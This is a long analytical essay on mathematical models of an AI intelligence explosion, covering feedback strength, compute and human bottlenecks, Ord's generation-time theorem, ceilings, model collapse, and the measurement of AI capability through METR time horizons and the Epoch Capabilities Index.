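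Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is the gap they estimate for American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

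They summarise the strength of the feedback in a number Φ, which plays the same role as the eigenvalue. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. The returns to research, λ/β, are only one-third in both, well below the usual threshold. Growth can still explode because, in the fast simulation, each 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 10 per cent more productive.

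The formula for Φ is exact only in the long run, when the share of tasks that need people approaches zero. Before then, because σ is below 1, the strength of each feedback changes as some inputs become plentiful. No single matrix describes the whole path, so Jones and Tonetti simulate it. Putting Φ = 2.06 and the initial growth rate of 4.2 per cent into the one-equation formula gives a singularity after 23 years, but in the simulation it takes about 40.

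Jones and Tonetti also run the slow simulation with all tasks eventually automated, with 3 per cent never automated, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in one case and falls back to a low rate in another, but the paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so data from those years might be little help in telling which path the economy is on.

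The weakest part of this work is the measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic" and test what happens if the true rate was half as high. In that case, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in American business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The model's parameters are also still changing. According to Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*, the model now uses σ = 0.2, and in its fastest scenario growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

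### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Hardware, like people, may be a weak link. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes hardware, and the stock of hardware does not grow in a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore treat research effort as a combination of labour and hardware for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them.

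If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as in the model without experiments. If σ equals 1, the requirement is stricter, because λ is multiplied by the weight of labour in research. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware caps total research effort, and growth could explode only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

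The table shows how much research effort increases when AI labour grows and hardware stays fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Labour up tenfold | Labour up a thousandfold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
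| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in labour already brings nearly all the possible gain. At σ = 0.8, there is still no singularity, but research effort could grow sixteenfold, which many people would call an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have responded by using much more computing per researcher. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

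But experiments also got bigger. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the most advanced models, the relevant input is the number of experiments of that size a company can afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that labour is a poor substitute for experiments. This specification gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

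Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 rules out an explosion unless β is negative.

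The size of a useful experiment may matter more. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of the full size, the same hardware supports a thousand times as many experiments. AI that was better than people at designing small experiments would increase that number further without new chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, so they could be understating what AI labour can do. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies also need hardware to run the AI researchers and to train the improved models, and either need could become a bottleneck.

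### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links are important. As AI labour becomes plentiful, each additional unit contributes less, so the entries of the feedback matrix shrink and an eigenvalue that starts above 1 can fall below it. But they argue that AI can also take over the tasks that cause the bottleneck, and that growth can still explode if this happens fast enough.

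The earlier cap shows how fast the share of tasks that need people, h, must fall. For extra AI labour to remain useful, (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) must rise about as fast as the amount of AI labour. At σ = 0.5, h must halve each time AI labour quadruples. If AI labour grows a millionfold, h must fall to a thousandth of its starting value at σ = 0.5, or to about one sixteen-thousandth at σ = 0.3. In a true singularity, AI labour becomes infinite at a finite date, so h must reach zero by then.

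Trammell and Korinek argue that wages rise as people become the scarce input, which makes it profitable to build machines for the remaining tasks. As long as such machines are possible at some cost, they eventually become worth building. This makes full automation likely at some point, but the argument can't be used to predict when.

Bayesian Investor objects to Jones and Tonetti mainly on timing, arguing that they extrapolate from machines that each did a few tasks, whereas modern AI learns skills that transfer between tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, after which σ between human and machine tasks will no longer matter. This follows within the model, because removing the last human task removes the bottleneck. The forecast is much less certain, because it extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to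 physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. However, AI research involves very little such work, so human weak links could disappear from research long before they disappear from the economy.

Automating tasks does not remove a shortage of physical inputs, but growth can still be fast despite the shortage. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources are fixed, earn 5 per cent of income and have an elasticity of substitution of 1 with everything else. If technology improves at a steady rate, fully automating production does not cause a singularity, but each percentage point of technical progress then yields 20 percentage points of growth instead of about 1.5.

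The supply of chips does grow over several years. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is very fast for an industry, but slow compared with a software explosion. In the earlier example with r = 1.2 and a first doubling that took a month, algorithmic efficiency grew a thousandfold in seven and a half months. The stock of chips would only slightly more than double in that time. If labour cannot replace experiments, research could speed up only about as fast as the stock of chips grew.

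## What happens to the infinity when each round takes time and resources run out?

In a differential equation, each improvement can speed up research immediately. In practice, an improvement to AI can help with the next one only after people or AI systems have tested it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. The term comes from fields such as epidemiology, where it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

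In AI, the generation time depends on what is being improved. Redesigning the software tools around a fixed model can take seconds, improving the training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. Ord argues that smooth equations hide these delays, and that the delays are a serious obstacle to a singularity.

### Rounds of fixed length

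Let A(n) be the ability of AI after n rounds. The stepped counterpart of dA/dt = f(A) is

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in the differential equation. If each round takes one time unit, the stepped version gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each number is slightly more than the square of the one before, so A grows as a double exponential but is finite at every date.

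However steep f is, A is still finite at any date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each added a finite amount. For example, with f(A) = e^A and a start from zero, A passes 10^19 in the fourth round but is still finite.

In differential equations, only a very narrow range of functions f gives growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. When rounds have a fixed length, every f that rises faster than in proportion to A gives such growth. Ord therefore regards it as the normal outcome of a runaway feedback loop, and a singularity as the exception.

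Doubling times can be misleading here. In the sequence above, the fifth round multiplies A by 1,807, which is almost 11 doublings, so the average doubling time in that round is about 9 per cent of a round, and it keeps falling towards zero. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might expect a singularity, even though the rounds are no shorter than at the start.

### Ord's theorem

Now let the rounds vary in length, and write T(n) for the length of the nth. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

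- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are.

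If both conditions hold, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, because the gains add up to infinity. Those rounds end before the date when all the generation times have run out. So A passes every level before that date, which is a singularity.

Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n time units and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the fourth round produces a 620-digit number about 2.1 time units after the start. There is still no singularity, because the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 time units and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity in this case, because the times add up to about 100.6 units while the gains add up to infinity.

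These examples also show how little a singularity may matter. One time unit before its singularity, the second process has raised A by only about 460, a level the first process passed in its third round. If A measured the power of a real technology, the process without a singularity would be much more alarming.

The theorem does not exclude a singularity if faster machines shorten their own rounds enough to keep the total time finite. Yudkowsky's simulated engineers meet this condition, because their intervals of 18 months, nine months and so on add up to 36 months. Ord notes that Moravec had found roughly where the threshold lies. The total time is infinite if the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, but only 1.64 times the length of the first round if the nth generation works n² times as fast.

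But if every round must take at least some minimum time, even a second, infinitely many rounds would take infinite time and there is no singularity. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. The loops that already take seconds improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon stop producing gains unless the slower parts improved too.

### Growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent

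In Ord's earlier example, ability grew by 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 points and compounds once a month, ability grows 310-fold in the first year and about 81-million-fold in two years. That is somewhat slower than the smooth formula e^(0.05t²), which gives about 1,300-fold after one year. Both grow super-exponentially, but neither ever becomes infinite.

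If A follows a hyperbola, by contrast, 1 divided by its growth rate falls by an equal amount each month until it reaches zero. Growth of 10, 15 and 30 per cent fits that pattern (the reciprocals are 10, 6.7 and 3.3), and A would become infinite in the fourth month. The two series differ by five percentage points in the second month, which is probably less than the error in any measure of AI ability.

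Monthly figures also don't measure the length of the rounds. A month in which ability grows by 30 per cent might contain a thousand short rounds or a small part of one long round. Applying the theorem would require measuring the generation time itself. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main stages of training.

### Feedback with a delay

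The delay can also go into a differential equation. If improvements take a time T to affect research, the rate of progress today depends on ability T units ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With a fixed delay, this equation has no singularity either. During the first T units of time, the right-hand side depends only on past values, which are known and finite, so A rises by a finite amount. That makes the right-hand side finite for the next T units, and so on.

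For example, suppose f(A) = A², the delay is one unit, and A equals 1 until t = 0. A then rises at a constant rate from 1 to 2 during the first unit, and reaches 4.3 at t = 2 and 13.3 at t = 3. Without the delay, it would become infinite at t = 1. A singularity can return if the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough, just as it can when the rounds get shorter.

Ord slightly prefers the stepped version because it keeps the separate rounds visible. The delay equation may suit a company that improves its systems continuously but has to wait for each change to take effect.

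### When is the smooth equation good enough?

All feedback takes some time, but a smooth model of it can still be useful, despite the theorem, when the delay is short. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, and the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound needs to cross the gap. These steps are short enough for a continuous model to be adequate for most purposes.

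The table shows what happens to f(A) = A² as the rounds get shorter and each adds proportionally less. With rounds of length h, the rule is A(n+1) = A(n) + h·A(n)².

| Length of a round | A at t = 1 | Time by which A has passed a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 1.08 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 1.01 |
| No steps | infinite | 0.999999 |

At t = 1 the smooth equation makes A infinite, when A is actually still finite however short the rounds are. But for rounds of 0.01, the equation gives the time for A to reach a million to within about 8 per cent. The approximation is good as long as each round adds only a small fraction to A, so that A takes many rounds to double.

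This gives a way to check the models of automated research. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, A first doubled in a month, and each later doubling took 93 per cent as long as the one before. If a round takes a week, the doubling time falls to one round after 21 doublings, when A has grown two-million-fold, so the smooth equation is fairly accurate for most of that growth. If a round takes three months, the equation is wrong from the start, because A would have to double several times before any improvements could take effect.

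### Retraining each generation

In early 2025, a leading AI model took about three months to train. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson asks whether retraining time would stop progress from accelerating. He starts from a middle estimate that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can halve the training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of making the model smarter.

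With retraining, the pace doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. This lowers p in the power law from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most. In an extreme case, if one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two and lower p from 2 to 1.5.

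These estimates assume that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 30 or 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until ability becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
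|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the model, retraining is continuous and can become more efficient without limit, so it delays the singularity by a factor of two to three and a half but never removes it. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run the AI, could shorten the delay. But Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot shorten a training run by splitting it across enough chips. This is a practical version of Ord's objection, because a minimum training time would rule out the infinity.

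### From a human pace to a machine pace

Even with a minimum generation time, growth can accelerate for a while. Suppose the first round takes 100 days, each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and every round doubles A. Infinitely many rounds would fit into 1,000 days, so A would become infinite on day 1,000. If no round can take less than 30 days, the first 12 rounds are unaffected, and A grows about 4,100-fold by day 718. After that it doubles every 30 days, and on day 1,000 it is about two million times its starting level.

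If the minimum round length is one day instead, 44 rounds are finished by day 990, and A has grown almost 18-trillion-fold. A still never becomes infinite, but someone who had planned for that to happen on day 1,000 would not have been badly misled.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow a similar course. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth is super-exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

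This sequence assumes that each round improves ability by a constant percentage. If each round added a constant *amount* instead, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. A super-exponential equation could describe the second phase well and still fail to predict the growth after it. The acceleration weakens towards the end of that phase, so no single curve is likely to fit all of it.

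### The ceiling

The standard equation for growth that levels off is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it falls to zero as A approaches K. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A0 − 1)·e^(−kt))

If k = 1, A starts at 1 and the ceiling is a million, A takes 9.2 time units to reach 10,000. By then its growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent. A takes another 4.6 units to reach half the ceiling and 4.6 more to reach 99 per cent of it. Data from the first four of the six orders of magnitude would therefore show little sign of the plateau and contain almost no information about its height.

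Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling K follows dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K). With the same start and ceiling, A has reached about 9 per cent of the ceiling at t = 1, when the unlimited curve becomes infinite. It reaches 99 per cent only about 0.00002 time units later, so a high ceiling removes the infinity without noticeably changing the date of the explosion.

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, and they could be very far apart. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and may be unable to predict a chaotic system. Energy and matter limit how much thinking one solar system can support. Long before that, progress could stop at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or the most that the available training data can teach. Flaws in the first systems might halt progress even sooner. An intelligence explosion need not end near perfect rationality, and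 two explosions that started differently might end at different levels.

When each round brings a large change, a system may overshoot its ceiling rather than settle there smoothly. With a ceiling of 100 and k = 2.5, the stepped logistic equation goes from 50 to 113, back to 77, and then up to 121. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a growth model where research gets harder as knowledge accumulates and old knowledge becomes obsolete. If knowledge rises far above its long-run trend, new ideas become too rare to replace the obsolete ones. Knowledge then falls back, research becomes easier, and the cycle repeats. The paper describes the parameters that produce complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, so the result shows only that stepped models can behave in ways that smooth ones do not.

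### How far away are the limits of software?

The size of a software intelligence explosion depends on how much better the algorithms can get. Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI can replace human researchers, algorithms could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They used the human brain as a guide to what efficient learning can achieve, then asked various people how far software might go beyond it. At recent rates of progress, an improvement of one order of magnitude takes roughly a year.

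They ran many simulations, drawing values at random from this range and from ranges for the returns to research and the initial speed-up. They put the chance of more than three years of progress within one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Both figures measure progress in years at the recent overall pace, which came partly from a growing stock of chips.

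The limits are the weakest part of the estimate. When readers objected that the range was too narrow, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater than in the simulations and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. By the method's own logic, the 20 per cent figure is therefore probably too low, although a wider range could also include lower ceilings.

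How much the limit matters depends on r. The times below assume that A first doubles in a month, as in the earlier cases, and ignore the slowdown close to the ceiling. With r = 1.2, A reaches a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude above its starting level after 11 months, and a ceiling 16 orders above it after 14.5 months. The higher ceiling makes the explosion ten billion times as big but only a few months longer. With r = 0.8, A takes three and a half years to rise by 6 orders of magnitude and 45 years to rise by 16, so the height of the ceiling has almost no effect on the early years.

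### Can power and bandwidth rule out a singularity?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions that companies and regulators could check with measurements from data centres. Their main inequality is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

Here I is the system's ability. The factor φ is the fastest improvement that the most limiting resource allows, whether that is electrical power, memory or data connections. The factor Φ describes how I affects the system's rate of improvement.

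As long as φ remains finite, the earlier integral test applies to Φ. There is no singularity if Φ rises in proportion to I or more slowly, but there can be one if Φ rises as I raised to any power above 1.

A limit on power or bandwidth therefore rules out a singularity only if the system's feedback on its own improvement is weak enough. With Φ(I) = I², halving the power supply might double the time until ability becomes infinite, but ability would still become infinite.

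The physics in the framework is sound but gives only a loose limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. To turn this rate into a limit on progress, Jafari and colleagues multiply it by the most ability that a system can gain per bit. Data-centre instruments cannot measure that maximum gain, and a better algorithm might raise it.

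The framework accounts for data through an overall exponent, which adds the effects of computing, data and energy to the effect of better algorithms. The framework gives AI-generated data less weight than real data. An exponent above 1 permits a singularity, but the exponent is defined by what happens as ability goes to infinity, a range where no measurements exist.

The proposed safety test is also easier to pass when the data are noisier. It assumes that the exponent is at most 1 unless there is strong evidence against this. If there is none, and the estimated Φ also passes the integral test, the framework certifies that there will be no singularity. Suppose a company estimates the exponent at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.25. The data do not exclude a value of 1 at the usual 5 per cent level, so the system passes the first part of the test even though the best estimate implies a singularity.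 A safety test should instead require strong evidence that the exponent is at most 1.

The measured exponent also depends on where the ability scale's zero is set. Jafari and colleagues say that adding a constant to every score changes nothing important, but it changes the exponent. If A grows exponentially, its exponent is 1. If A has reached 10 and the company adds 10 to all its scores, the measured exponent becomes 2, even though the system hasn't changed.

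One of their worked cases is also inconsistent. In this case, investment capital becomes infinite at a finite date, and they conclude that ability stays finite if its own exponent is at most 1. But they also assume that the total push from investment becomes infinite by that date, which would make ability infinite too.

The inequality is correct, and the power and bandwidth limits could help estimate how fast progress can be in the near future. But nobody can check the conditions for ruling out a singularity in the way the framework is supposed to allow.

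### Learning from its own output

Ord's second condition fails if the gains shrink too quickly. This could happen if AI systems learned mainly from text that earlier AI systems had written. Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, studies this kind of recursive training. Let Q(n) be the probabilities with which the nth model produces each possible text, and P the corresponding probabilities in human data. If a share α of the training data comes from people and the rest from the current model, then with unlimited samples the next model is

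Q(n+1) = αP + (1 − α)Q(n)

If α is zero, the next model is identical to the current one, so more or faster rounds of training produce no improvement.

Finite samples make matters worse, because a kind of text that the model produces once in a thousand attempts has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand. If it is missing, a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Over many rounds the output becomes less varied, a process known as model collapse. A steady supply of human data prevents this. At α = 0.1, the model gets 90 per cent closer to the human data in 22 rounds, though it approaches P without ever going beyond it.

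Zenil argues that training a system on its own output is not self-improvement without a way of judging the results that comes from outside the model, but does not claim that every system trained this way collapses. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related weakness, citing work from 2023 in which models that revised their own text stopped improving after a few rounds, and work from 2024 in which models often failed to correct mistakes even when told where they were.

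The equation for Q does not describe an AI system that trains on checked results. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, and a test reliably identifies the correct programs. With 20 independent attempts, the model has an 88 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once. Training on the successful programs can then teach the next model to solve most such problems at the first attempt. The model wrote all of this training data, but using the test to select the correct programs added information that the model lacked.

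An unreliable test is less useful. If it also passes 20 per cent of the wrong programs, only 36 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. Running the same test again does not help, because the same wrong programs pass every time. The model may learn to write more of them. So Zenil's requirement for independent judgement is reasonable, but AI developers can already meet it wherever they can run a program or measure whether a new training method works better. It is harder to meet for research decisions whose value takes years to become clear.

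Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data will become harder to get as AI overtakes people. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, but no human can demonstrate superhuman research. When AI invents new techniques, its successors will also have no textbooks, discussions or large bodies of code to learn them from. Systems would have to think for longer to produce better examples, or design harder problems with answers they can check.

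Forethought argues that this handicap would be about the same at every stage. Each step might take 50 per cent longer, but if the steps were getting shorter, they would continue to do so. In the terms of Ord's theorem, multiplying every generation time by 1.5 also multiplies their total by 1.5, so a finite total stays finite. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. It gives more weight to the possibility that some algorithmic advances work only with ever larger training runs. If half of past progress was of this kind, r would be half the usual estimate, so 1.2 would become 0.6 and the acceleration would stop.

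The argument about data is persuasive if the handicap is constant. That is least certain for checking, which may get harder as the work gets more advanced. Suppose each round would take 10 per cent less time than the last, but harder checking adds 12 per cent to that shorter time. Each round then takes slightly longer than the one before, so the total time is infinite and the singularity never arrives.

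## Can intelligence be a single number in an equation?

In recent models, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural scale because an algorithm that needs half the computation is twice as efficient. But Good's argument was about intelligence, and an equation such as dA/dt = kA^p has no definite meaning for intelligence unless somebody can say what it would mean for intelligence to double.

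Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Most benchmarks count the tasks a system can do, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. The second is that even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine what number each system should get. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise the second difficulty.

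### The same progress on two scales

Suppose one researcher measures ability by A and another by its logarithm, B = log(A). If A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k and B rises in a straight line. The first researcher reports exponential progress and the second reports linear progress, although both measure the same AI systems.

Chess is a real example. In the statistical model behind the Elo rating, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Ord notes that some papers nevertheless present chess as a field where AI improves only linearly, in contrast to other fields.

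Gregory Lewis (2026) is more sceptical in *General capability*. Telling whether AI progress is accelerating requires a scale like Celsius, where each unit represents the same amount. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but Lewis doubts that they show by how much. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for instance, the first few per cent might matter more than all the rest.

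### What survives a change of scale

Ord replies that the choice between A and log(A) doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does log(A). The earlier integral test gives the same result on either scale, because it adds up the time each small gain takes, and changing the scale changes the size of a gain but not how long it takes.

The hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t) solves dA/dt = A². In terms of B = ln A, the equation becomes dB/dt = e^B, the earlier example of a singularity with very little warning. Both A and B become infinite at t = 1.

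Whether growth counts as "exponential" depends on how intelligence is measured. If dA/dt = A·log(A), for example, A grows as a double exponential, while log(A) grows as an ordinary exponential. The exponent p can also change with the measure. If A has p = 1.5 and is growing by 20 per cent a year, the formula t* = 1/((p − 1)g) gives a singularity in ten years. Somebody who measured A² instead would find an exponent of 1.25 and growth of 40 per cent a year, which also gives ten years.

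Cunningham and colleagues use a similar cancellation to include intelligence in a model even though it has no natural unit. In their loop, better algorithms raise AI capability, and capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities. Squaring every capability score doubles the first elasticity and halves the second, so the product doesn't change. This answers much of the objection, since a model can start and end with algorithmic efficiency, which has a meaningful scale, and use capability only as an intermediate step.

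### An infinity that means 100 per cent

Ord's reply fails when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong, and this error rate falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
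| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows dA/dt = A²/50, a power law with p = 2. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the first four years would predict the date of the singularity exactly, but on that date the system merely stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to show that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates.

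Some measures of AI ability could therefore reach infinity without breaking any physical law. But Ord doubts that such measures would drive an explosion. His theorem requires the generation time to shorten, and working longer without a failure need not shorten it, because it does not make a system faster.

Lewis's objection matters in this example because, if the data only rank systems, any scale that preserves the ranking is as good as any other, including A/(1 + A), which never exceeds 1. For the hyperbola above, this measure equals 1/(2 − t) and rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1. Anyone who claims that ability will become infinite therefore needs a reason to prefer a scale without a maximum. Computational efficiency provides one, but a ranking of benchmark results does not.

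### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

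Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about METR's updated test, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The doubling time has therefore fallen from about seven and a half months to about three and a half.

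The longest horizons are very uncertain because the test has few tasks that long. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gives about seven seconds. This extrapolation goes far beyond the useful range of the data, but it shows why a five-hour horizon does not mean that one can leave a model alone for five hours.

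A simple model shows how the horizon could go to infinity. Suppose a system has a constant chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour's worth of work. At 1 per cent an hour its horizon is 69 hours, at 0.1 per cent it is 693 hours, and at zero it is infinite. (Real systems are more complicated. In this model the 50 per cent horizon is three times the 80 per cent one, whereas for Claude Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times as long, so length is not the only thing that makes a task hard.)

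An infinite horizon would matter greatly in practice, because AI could then do this kind of work reliably on tasks of any length. But Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

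1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model therefore scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of about 145. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, because WeirdML has a shallower slope. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

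Epoch AI describes this scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but the benchmark scores alone cannot establish that. With X = e^C and Y = e^D, the formula becomes X^α/(X^α + Y^α), which fits every score exactly as well. Cunningham and colleagues use X as their measure of capability. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On Cunningham's scale, this is a 1.2-million-fold increase every year.

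The index and the time horizon are related in much the same way as B and A. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by about seven each year. Linear growth in the ECI is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the horizon.

An upward bend on the ECI is more informative. If A grew hyperbolically, the slope of log(A) would double each time half the remaining time before the singularity had passed. So far the data look more like a single jump in the slope. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

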